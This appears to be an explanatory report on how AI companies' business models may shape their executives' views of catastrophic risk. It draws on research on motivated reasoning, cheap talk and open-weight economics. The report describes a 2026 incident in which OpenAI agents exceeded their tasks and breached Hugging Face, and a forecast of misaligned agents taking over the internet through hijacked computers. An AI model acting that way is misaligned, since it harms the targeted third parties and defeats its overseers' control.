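# Business models and incentives behind AI executives' views on catastrophic risk

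## What is the dispute over AI executives' motives?

The heads of the leading artificial intelligence companies disagree about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe, and since September 2026 they have also openly disputed each other's motives. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, want the industry to slow down because they think advanced AI could escape human control. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, thinks that people who issue such warnings must have some other reason for doing so.

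In this report, catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. It does not include job losses or fake images, however serious. People could cause a catastrophe by misusing AI, for instance to make and spread a lethal disease, or AI systems could cause one by acting against the wishes of the people who run them. An executive may worry about one of these and not the other. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because the company has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The company cannot recall the model after releasing it.

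Nine companies matter most to the argument, and they earn their money, or hope to, in different ways:

- Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, mainly to businesses and software developers.
- OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and access to its models, and has begun to sell advertising.
- Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, and a growing part from cloud computing and the AI models it offers there.
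- Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, and has released many open-weight models.
- Microsoft sells software and cloud computing to organisations, with AI assistants built in, and owns a large stake in OpenAI.
- Nvidia sells the chips on which much of the industry trains and runs its models.
- SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, sells rocket launches, satellite internet and subscriptions to xAI's chatbot, Grok.
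- Mistral, a French company, releases many of its models as open weights and charges companies and governments for hosting, adapting and supporting them.
- AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started after leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, hopes to sell industry "world models", systems that learn how physical surroundings behave.

### The two charges

The charge against the sceptics is that their view of the risk follows from what they sell. In mid-September, Martindale (2026) found in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that Western frontier developers favoured a slowdown, while open-weight proponents were "far less keen". Commercial interests might explain the split. Slower training means fewer chips sold. A rule that held developers responsible for what users do with a model would most burden a company that gives its model to anyone who wants it. A seller of advertising or office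 software benefits if the public sees AI as an ordinary product. The charge can hold even if nobody is lying. Its basis is that an outsider who knew only what each company sells could have guessed most of the leaders' opinions in advance, and that opinions formed on evidence ought to be harder to guess.

The opposite charge is that executives' warnings follow their companies' commercial position just as closely. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News on 27 September, suggested that the two companies could gain influence before the American midterm elections and money from their expected stock market listings. Experts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team,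 objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI in weapons.

This second charge is persuasive mainly because the people who say that AI could end humanity keep building it and ask investors to pay for the work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Critics have this combination in mind, although the warning is weak evidence about sincerity either way, since companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits. Amodei replies that if careful companies refuse to build the technology, humanity either loses its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian states.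 That may be right, but it is also the argument a company would need if it wanted to continue.

Neither position was new in 2026. The journalist Garrison Lovely has collected technology executives' statements about the danger up to the end of 2024, and some of them count against both charges. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical", years before Meta had an open-weight language model to defend. So neither man made up his view to suit the product it is now said to protect, though both may have had other interests at the time. Lovely quotes a passage from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* in which Zuckerberg invites Musk to dinner to talk him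 out of his fears, partly because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that Facebook's move into AI would do harm.

### September to December 2026

The dispute grew out of accidents over the summer. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July that their models had acted beyond their assigned tasks. In the gravest case, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their assignment. The agents breached the security of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the case was named after the company.

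On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned in a post on X. He wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* the next day that Coxon had left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. By then the post had more than 115 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

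Amodei's own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), followed on 12 September. It uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, not halting training. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which could outrun anyone's ability to understand the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He argued that within six to twelve months, a more capable and equally badly aligned group of agents might take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

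His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much as employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

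Amodei noted in the same essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it regulates. He also argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which will not have calmed those critics. Supporters would see this as the reason the plan could work, since a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors, while critics would see an offer to slow those competitors down too.

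Competitors quickly expressed support. Altman agreed on the "need to pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026), and told his staff that OpenAI was considering its own slowdown. Musk posted "Dario is right". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports both reactions and adds that the week before, OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards.

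President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Zuckerberg rejected a collective slowdown, arguing that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace (ABC News, *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House*, 2026). Huang told CBS that the chance of the world ending by 2030 was "0%", called such warnings irresponsible and said of the people giving them that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He also called concern about AI safety legitimate and said that engineers, working under existing law, should deal with it (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026).

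On 29 September the two camps had lunch at the White House. The guests included Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). That afternoon OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with "four layers of controls and auditing" that include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who had dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The accord is voluntary and both Huang and Amodei could sign it, so it is very little evidence of what either of them believes.

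The companies that warn of catastrophic risk grew more specific in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman published a post titled "People must remain in control of the future". They wanted frontier labs to agree on how far AI may surpass people, with limits that loosen as safety techniques improve, and said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than give up human control (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, stresses that each step up would require safeguards first.

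Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also came out in November. It sets out five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei still thought a complete stop was neither feasible nor desirable. He also claimed that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If this is true, those decisions are stronger evidence of motive than an essay.

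### Four questions

The dispute mixes four separate questions: what executives say, what they believe, why they believe it, and whether it is true.

Huang's "0%" was about the end of the world by 2030. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, compares it with his remark a few weeks earlier that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and presents the change as a hardening of his position. It may be one, but the two remarks do not contradict each other. Amodei's most definite forecast was of a hijacked internet and an enormous repair bill, which is very bad but falls short of catastrophic risk as defined above. Both men could be right about those claims. They disagree about what comes afterwards. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing as models become more powerful, while Huang says the dire public warnings have no basis in science.

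Executives' statements may not reflect their beliefs, because some may be strategic, made for their effect on others whether or not the speaker believes them. Coxon's post was mainly testimony to the public that people inside the labs mean what they say. Hubinger's answer supports this for at least one senior colleague, but it doesn't show that their fears are well founded.

Even a sincere belief can have several origins. The executive may have found the evidence convincing, or may have engaged in motivated reasoning, which means unknowingly judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Selection is another possible origin, since people choose, or are chosen for, companies that fit what they already think. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. If so, much of the worry inside Anthropic probably came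 from views that staff already held when they joined, not from the company's finances.

Huang's remark on CBS shows how easily these questions are confused. He said that the warnings made no sense to him, and so the people giving them must have ulterior reasons. But people often sincerely believe false things, so Huang would need further evidence to show that they are insincere. In the same interview, he said that he did not know what their motives were. His critics make the opposite mistake if they conclude that the danger is real because Nvidia profits from denying it. An executive's motive can affect how much their word should count with a listener who can't check the evidence, but it doesn't change what the agents in the Hugging Face incident did or what more capable ones could do.

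## How does financial interest shape belief, and how far should a listener discount it?

An executive's opinion about catastrophic risk can match the company's financial interest because of strategic statement, motivated reasoning or selection, or because the executive held the belief first and built the company around it. These four explanations are hard to tell apart from outside the company.

### Four routes

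The simplest way financial interest can shape executives' stated views is by giving them a reason to misstate what they believe. The head of a chip company might privately put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten but tell an interviewer it is zero, because frightened governments restrict chip sales. The head of a frontier lab might call the risk grave while privately thinking it negligible, because frightened governments write rules that only rich labs can afford to follow. If executives are doing this, what they say in public should differ from what they say in private and vary with the audience. Their public claims should also change soon after the company's interest does, unless they have repeated them for so long that dropping them would be embarrassing.

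An executive engaged in motivated reasoning sincerely believes what suits their financial interest, so they will say the same thing in private as in public and will be baffled or offended by any suggestion of bias. Their opinion should lean towards that interest most where the evidence is ambiguous, and yield to the evidence where it is clear. If the interest changes, the opinion should change too, but slowly, because the executive has to find new arguments first.

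An executive's opinions may suit the job because of who gets selected for it. A board that wants someone to sell chips is unlikely to appoint a person who worries a great deal about what the chips will do. If selection explains the match, the executive should have held the opinion before taking the job and should still hold it after leaving. Selection also operates across the industry, since people who think building frontier AI is indefensible mostly do not run frontier labs, and neither do people who think the technology will never matter much. Executives would therefore be a poor sample of informed opinion even if they all reasoned flawlessly.

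In the reverse case, belief comes first and shapes the financial interest. A founder who thinks catastrophe far-fetched has little reason to keep a model's parameters secret and may build a business on open-weight releases, while one who fears catastrophe may start a lab that promises to be more careful than its rivals. Critics who later notice how well the business fits the opinion may get the causation backwards. A listener can check whether the opinion predates the business, and perhaps whether the founder turned down more profitable businesses because they did not fit the opinion. Altman's warning of 2015 and Zuckerberg's dismissal of 2016 are both early enough to fit this pattern. But an early date only helps show how an opinion began, and money may have sustained it since.

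Several of these processes can affect the same person. Someone might join a company because of a mild opinion, overstate it because the job rewards doing so, and eventually believe the stronger version.

### Experiments on motivated reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed several decades of psychological research and concluded that people believe what they want to believe only if they can find a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Their search for that justification is biased, because they remember the facts that help and apply the standards of proof that suit them, without noticing that a different wish would have led them to different facts.

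In a 1987 experiment, Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Prior beliefs alone could explain this result, since heavy coffee drinkers may already have thought coffee was safe, and critics in the 1970s had raised similar objections to all the research on how motives affect belief. But men presumably shared the women's background beliefs and had nothing to fear from the article, and among them caffeine consumption made no such difference. It also made no difference among women when the article described the health risks as not serious.

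A better design assigns people a motive at random. Klein and Kunda told participants that they would play a history quiz either with a certain man or against him, then showed him answering every sample question correctly. Participants who expected to play with him thought he was better at history than those who expected to play against him did. The future opponents attributed more of his success to luck and thought the average student was good at the quiz too. They still rated him above average, because they had just watched him get a perfect score.

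People also need enough evidence to build a case for the conclusion they want. Kunda describes an experiment in which men who expected to date a woman rated her as no more likeable than men who did not, apparently because they had only a few dull facts about her tastes in food and colour. Evidence about catastrophic risk from AI is plentiful and indecisive, which strongly favours motivated reasoning. Technical skill may not protect people much from this bias. Kunda suspected that people who badly want to be right as well as to reach a particular conclusion might show more bias, because harder thinking produces better justifications, but nobody had seriously tested the idea when she wrote. The legal scholar Dan Kahan says in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that some researchers have found that expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion.

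Saying something can also help make a person believe it. In a 1959 experiment that Kunda discusses, Festinger and Carlsmith got people to describe a boring task as "very enjoyable". On a scale from −5 to 5, people ordinarily rated the task −0.45, but those who had praised it rated it 1.35, which was higher but still well short of "very enjoyable". Later research suggests that this happens mainly when people speak freely and can foresee that some harm will follow. An executive who first says something for strategic reasons may well come to half believe it.

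### The same case file, read from opposite sides

The closest laboratory parallel to the dispute between AI executives comes from research on lawsuits. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) describes the original experiment, published in 1995 by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues. Pairs of students read the same papers from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. A judge had read those papers and set an award of $30,560, which the students did not know. Each student privately predicted the award, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000 of it. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and paid legal costs for every five minutes without one.

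The researchers randomly assigned students to be plaintiff or defendant. Some students learned their side before reading the case papers, and others only after reading them and making their predictions. Students who knew their side while reading disagreed more about what the judge would award, and fewer of them settled. Selection can't explain this, because nobody chose a side. Strategic misstatement can't easily explain it either, since the other party never saw the predictions and a student who exaggerated would probably have lost the bonus.

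Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages of material on a case. In the ordinary version of the exercise, plaintiffs predicted awards that were on average $21,783 higher than their opponents' predictions, when the true award was about $30,000. Other students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before they bargained. Their gap was $4,676, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% in the ordinary version. In the team's earlier research, telling people about the bias had no effect, as they expected to see it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune.

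That last finding describes both charges in the AI dispute rather well, since each camp has noticed that money could distort the other's judgement. Kahan similarly warns in Discover that people who find motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them may be engaging in it themselves.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Fewer pairs again settled when they knew their sides before reading, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian comparison of the two experiments leaned towards no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success, partly because they could trace the fall in settlements to the extra weight people gave to arguments for their own side. Their results are a good reason not to apply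 the earlier dollar figures to other settings.

Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) report that it also appeared in a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Summarising earlier research, Stark and Milyavsky write that lawyers who represent a client are, on average, prone to overconfidence and self-serving ideas of fairness.

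### Company-funded drug studies

The students had a few dollars or part of a course grade at stake. Drug companies have far more, and medical researchers have spent years measuring the effect. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). On harmful side effects, the reviewers had only four papers and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

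Sloppy methods do not explain this. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on nearly all the standard checks for bias, and did better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) reports the researchers' suggestion that sponsors may influence a study through the way they frame its question or design it. For example, a company can get the result it wants from a well-run trial by comparing its new drug with a poorly chosen alternative.

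The senior author, Lisa Bero, told the university that the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias. That claim is stronger than the review's own grades for the quality of its evidence, which were moderate for whether products worked and low for conclusions. Sponsors also weren't assigned to studies at random. Companies may prefer to pay for trials of products that already look promising, which would explain part of the gap.

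An AI company, like a drug company, chooses which tests to run on its own products and which results to publish. An executive can therefore give a misleading impression of the risk without saying anything false or thinking carelessly about the results they have. But the review of drug trials does not justify ignoring interested parties altogether. Sponsorship made favourable findings about a quarter to a third more common, and many of the drugs in sponsored trials do work.

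### What carries over to executives

The general mechanism probably applies to executives too, since they also have to interpret a mass of ambiguous evidence and have far more at stake than the students did. Babcock and colleagues doubted that even experienced litigants would learn from losing in court, because it is easier to blame an unfair judge than one's own judgement. Someone who forecasts the chance of an AI catastrophe gets even less feedback than a litigant, because a year without one is compatible with both a low risk and a fairly high one.

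No experiment has measured how far a stake of several billion dollars moves a person's estimate of the chance of human extinction, so the experimental figures can't be applied to AI executives. The experiments also found differences between groups, which makes them a poor guide to bias in any one person. A plaintiff who predicted an award of $50,000 might have predicted the same amount if they had been the defendant. Similarly, someone who knows that Huang runs Nvidia has a reason to suspect bias in his view of the risk, but can't work out what he would think if he worked in an unrelated industry.

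The students also had only one interest in the case, which the researchers had given them, while executives have chosen several. They own shares, but they also have reputations and families, and they would not survive human extinction. They have a self-image to protect as well, and Kunda notes that people tend to revise their opinions when their own conduct threatens their view of themselves as decent and intelligent. Anyone who builds frontier AI has this kind of motive to think that the danger is small, or that it is large but the world is safer with them among the builders. The second belief lets a person sincerely fear a technology and keep developing it, and it deserves as much suspicion as the first.

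### Motive and truth

An opinion could be correct even if someone holds it only because they own shares in a company. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and so is accepting one for that reason. Companies that make smoke alarms earn more when people fear fire, but house fires are still a real danger.

The fallacy is easiest to avoid when the speaker gives reasons that others can examine. A security specialist can assess whether the network of hijacked computers that Amodei fears would survive attempts to remove it, and Anthropic's revenue has no bearing on the answer. Because of Amodei's motive, the specialist should still wonder what he left out, as a careful reader of a sponsored drug trial would, and look for the missing evidence, perhaps in the arguments of somebody with the opposite interest.

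Sometimes, though, an executive offers little more than their word. They say they know the technology from the inside and that it does, or does not, frighten them. A listener who cannot check this is relying on the speaker, so it matters whether the speaker would say the same thing whatever the truth was. It is therefore no fallacy for that listener to consider the speaker's motive. Most voters and legislators are in this position most of the time.

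### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from such statements when the speaker knows the truth but has different interests from the listener. In the model, the speaker's message reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and it can be more precise when the two parties' interests are closer.

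An invented example shows why. A minister wants to match the strictness of AI rules, on a scale from 0 to 100, to the severity of the risk. The minister initially considers every level of severity equally likely. An adviser knows the true level but always wants rules 10 points stricter than that level warrants. If the minister believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 to them. The minister would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would add more, and the figures would soon be meaningless.

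By the formula in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from an MIT course, the adviser can still credibly report something cruder, whether the severity is above or below 30. On hearing "below", the minister sets the rules at 15, the middle of that range, and on hearing "above", at 65. An adviser who knows that the severity is exactly 30 wants the rules at 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, and so gains nothing by misreporting. At any lower severity the adviser prefers 15, and at any higher severity 65. Even this report would stop being credible if the adviser wanted rules 25 or more points too strict. If the adviser wanted rules 10 points too lax, the dividing line would be at 70.

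Wolitzky explains that when a listener has only two options, a speaker who wants the same decision whatever the truth is, as a salesman always wants the sale, conveys no information. Economists call this babbling. However, a seller with two products who doesn't care which one the customer buys can be believed about which is better, and in Wolitzky's example this honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, an executive who wants the public to stay calm may be a fairly good guide to which of two AI dangers is worse, as long as both are equally bad for business, but a poor guide to how bad either of them is.

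Real executives are only partly in this position. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one extreme and information that a speaker can withhold but not falsify at the other. A television interview is close to cheap talk. A stock market prospectus is further from it, because investors can sue over false statements, and costly signals (actions that would be unprofitable for someone who lacked the belief) are further still. Sobel and Crawford also assume that the speaker knows the truth, but nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe, so a listener has to allow for honest error as well as strategy.

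### How far should a warning or a denial move a listener?

A listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence, to decide how much weight to give an executive's warning. In an example with invented numbers, the listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is serious. An executive with no particular stake in the matter then warns that it is. This executive would give the warning with probability 0.9 if the risk were serious and 0.3 if it were not.

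In 1,000 situations like this one, the risk would be serious in 100, and the executive would warn of it in 90 of those. The executive would also mistakenly warn in 270 of the other 900. Only 90 of the 360 warnings would be correct, so a listener who hears one should raise the probability of serious risk from 10% to 25%.

The same arithmetic applies to speakers with something to gain or lose. Here "silence" means the speaker had the chance to make the statement and did not.

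| Speaker and statement | Chance of the statement if the risk is serious | Chance of it if the risk is not serious | Listener's belief after the statement | Listener's belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake, warns | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| Gains from alarm, warns | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% | 5.3% |
| Loses from alarm, warns | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% | 5.5% |
| Sells the product, denies the risk | 0.8 | 0.95 | 8.6% | 31% |

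When a speaker gains from alarm and would probably warn even if the risk weren't serious, their warning raises the listener's estimate of the chance that it is serious only from 10% to about 11%. A warning from a speaker who loses by it has by far the largest effect. It is a statement against interest, a claim that harms the person who makes it if others believe it. The speaker in the example warns only half the time when the risk is serious but hardly ever when it isn't, and the effect on the listener depends on the ratio between those two probabilities.

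The seller's denial lowers the listener's estimate slightly, to 8.6%. It is weak evidence of safety as long as the seller is at least a little more likely to deny the risk when it isn't serious, so the listener should not treat it as a sign that the seller has something to hide, as people sometimes do. If the seller has the chance to deny the risk and doesn't, that is much stronger evidence, and it raises the listener's estimate to 31%.

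These calculations depend only on how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if the facts were different, not on whether the speaker is lying. An executive who sincerely reasoned their way to a convenient belief, and would have done so on almost any evidence, tells a listener no more than one who made it up. Selection likewise weakens testimony, so if most of Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic were afraid before they arrived, their fear is weaker evidence about what they have seen there. Showing that a speaker is sincere answers the accusation of dishonesty, which matters for other reasons, such as predicting what the speaker will do next.

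Much of the disagreement over executives who warn of catastrophic risk is about which row of the table they belong in. If Amodei's warnings help Anthropic raise money and burden its rivals, they deserve about as much weight as those in the second row (11%). If they mainly frighten customers and invite regulation, they are closer to the third (53%). That difference is far too large to settle by assumption. A listener who thinks the two readings equally likely should arrive at about 15%, well below the midpoint, because speakers who profit from alarm give many more warnings than speakers who suffer from it, so any given warning probably came from one who profits.

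Additional warnings add less evidence when the speakers share an interest or a source. Three executives like the one in the first row, each judging the evidence independently, would together raise the probability from 10% to 75%. If all three warned because of a shared interest, or because they had read the same report, the second and third warnings would add nothing to the first. Altman and Musk quickly supported Amodei's call for pacing, but all three run frontier labs and had seen the same incidents in the news, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions. The same discount applies to Huang and Zuckerberg, whose companies could both lose from a slowdown. Agreement between people whose interests conflict is harder to attribute to those interests. A listener would have better reason to change their mind if Huang said the danger was grave, or Amodei said it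 had passed, than if either side received more endorsements from its own members.

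## Why might companies that release open-weight models play down catastrophic risk?

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its ability to deal with problems that arise later. Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that a company running a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it, change what it will do and cut off anyone who misuses it. After an uncontrolled release, he said, the model is "entirely out of your hands" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*). Defenders of open weights accept this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter also signed by Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and many others, concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. There is little reason to doubt this concession, since it weakens the signatories' own case.

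Fear of catastrophe creates a commercial problem for companies that can't recall their models. The law could deal with an insulting picture by punishing whoever asked for it, but punishing someone after a pandemic does little good. People who fear a pandemic therefore want rules that act earlier, such as tests before release, monitoring for misuse and a power to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. At the 2023 hearing, Amodei backed a recall power because he expected tests to sometimes pass unsafe models. A closed lab could obey a recall order quickly. An open-weight developer couldn't, so it could comply with such a law only by never releasing a model that might be recalled. An executive whose company depends on open releases therefore has reason to hope that catastrophe is unlikely or a long way off, and that lawmakers think so too.

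### Who gains when models become cheap

Some companies give away models that are expensive to train because they earn their money from something else. The software developer Joel Spolsky explained the logic in a 2002 essay, *Strategy Letter V*. A complement is a product that people use with another, as they use petrol with cars. When a product's complements get cheaper, demand for the product rises. Spolsky observed that smart companies try to turn their complements into commodities, cheap goods that are much the same whoever supplies them. IBM paid programmers to write free software while it earned more and more from consulting.

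For example, suppose a lab sells a billion units of AI a year (a unit might be a large batch of text) at $10 each, and an advertising company buys 200 million of them. Then someone releases a free model of the same quality, and the price drops to $1, roughly the cost of running the model per unit. If customers buy as much as before, the lab loses $9 billion a year in revenue and the advertising company saves $1.8 billion. Customers would buy more at the lower price, but the lab would have to sell ten billion units a year to match its old revenue.

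If the advertising company could train such a model itself for $1 billion, the savings would cover the cost in under seven months. But it would save just as much by keeping the model private, so the savings don't explain why it would publish the weights. Publishing helps the company indirectly. Outsiders improve the model at no charge, and toolmakers build around it. A competing lab also loses revenue that it might have spent on products that draw users away from the company. The advertising company itself loses little revenue by publishing, because it wasn't selling access to models.

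The same figures support the opposite charge, that labs exaggerate the risk. A law against releasing the free model would cost the advertising company $1.8 billion a year and could be worth up to $9 billion to the lab. The lab's other customers get most of the benefit of cheap models, $7.2 billion. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which builds its software on other companies' models, said that Chinese open-weight models could "apply some price pressure, which is something we would all welcome". *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him and concludes that everyone who has spoken up for open models has a business interest in them, even if some of the concern is genuine.

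### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published when Meta released its Llama 3.1 models, that selling access to AI models is not Meta's business, so giving Llama away does not undercut its revenue as it would a closed provider's. He gave this difference as one reason why several closed providers lobby governments against open source. He also wanted Meta never to depend on a competitor's AI, and complained about the limits Apple places on what Meta's apps can do. He added that Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data centre designs and letting suppliers standardise on them.

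In a passage of the letter that appears in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg also makes a public-interest argument that open source will keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". On safety, he separates unintended harm from deliberate misuse. He counts most catastrophic scenarios as unintended harm, calls them science fiction, and argues that open models are safer here because many people can examine them. For misuse, he proposes asking whether a model helps a criminal more than a web search would. He expects large institutions with plenty of computing power to hold smaller bad actors in check, and thinks hostile states would steal closed models.

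Zuckerberg deserves credit for stating his interest openly, but disclosure doesn't remove bias. The students who argued over the motorcycle accident knew which side they were on and were still biased. His argument also works best for the models of its time. Comparing a model with a web search makes sense if the model mostly repeats what is on the web, but much less if it can plan an experiment and correct the user's mistakes. In an April 2024 interview that Lovely quotes, he had said only that nothing the field was working on "in the next year" came near the more existential risks, which leaves room for a different view of stronger models. A year after the letter, he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*).

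### Mistral and Hugging Face

Mistral has no advertising business to support it. It benefits when customers worry more about depending on a closed supplier than about the harm open-weight models might cause. In July 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned businesses that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over their customers. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* points out that this argument also promotes Mistral's own products.

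Mensch has dismissed the danger and questioned his rivals' motives for years. In 2024 he told TIME, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models", and said that European lawmakers should regulate the uses of general-purpose models rather than the models themselves. That spring he called the fascination with AI outsmarting humans "very religious" and said it wasn't safe to let American competitors set the ground rules (Hogg, 2024). By June 2026 he was accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "marketing de la peur" (the marketing of fear) and of wanting regulation to stop others catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

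*'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late September Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate was a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down. This is in tension with his accusation in June that fear of AI was just marketing, because a rival can only be negligent about a real hazard. Both accusations could be right, since a company might be careless about today's systems and exaggerate the dangers of tomorrow's. But Mensch's view of the motive changed over the summer while his conclusion, that nobody should slow Mistral down, stayed the same. In October he again played down apocalyptic risks while promising that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

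Hugging Face makes its money by hosting other people's models, most of them open, and selling tools for them, so it too gains when more companies release their weights. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told a US House committee in June 2023 that openness prevents black-box systems and makes companies more accountable. Hugging Face and Mistral signed the July 2026 letter, which attributes the danger to their closed competitors. The signatories say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that a handful of them would be single points of failure for everyone who relies on them.

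Hugging Face had an unusually good reason to think so that month, because agents from OpenAI, a closed lab, had broken into its systems. The incident is evidence that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe, but it is poor evidence that releasing them would help. OpenAI could at least stop running its agents. If their weights had been public, nobody could have stopped all the copies other people were running.

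### SB 1047 and later rules

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 addressed catastrophic risk from AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and be able to shut them down completely. Meta objected that the bill would discourage open releases by making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. LeCun, who was then at Meta, said that the existential risk behind the bill was an illusion.

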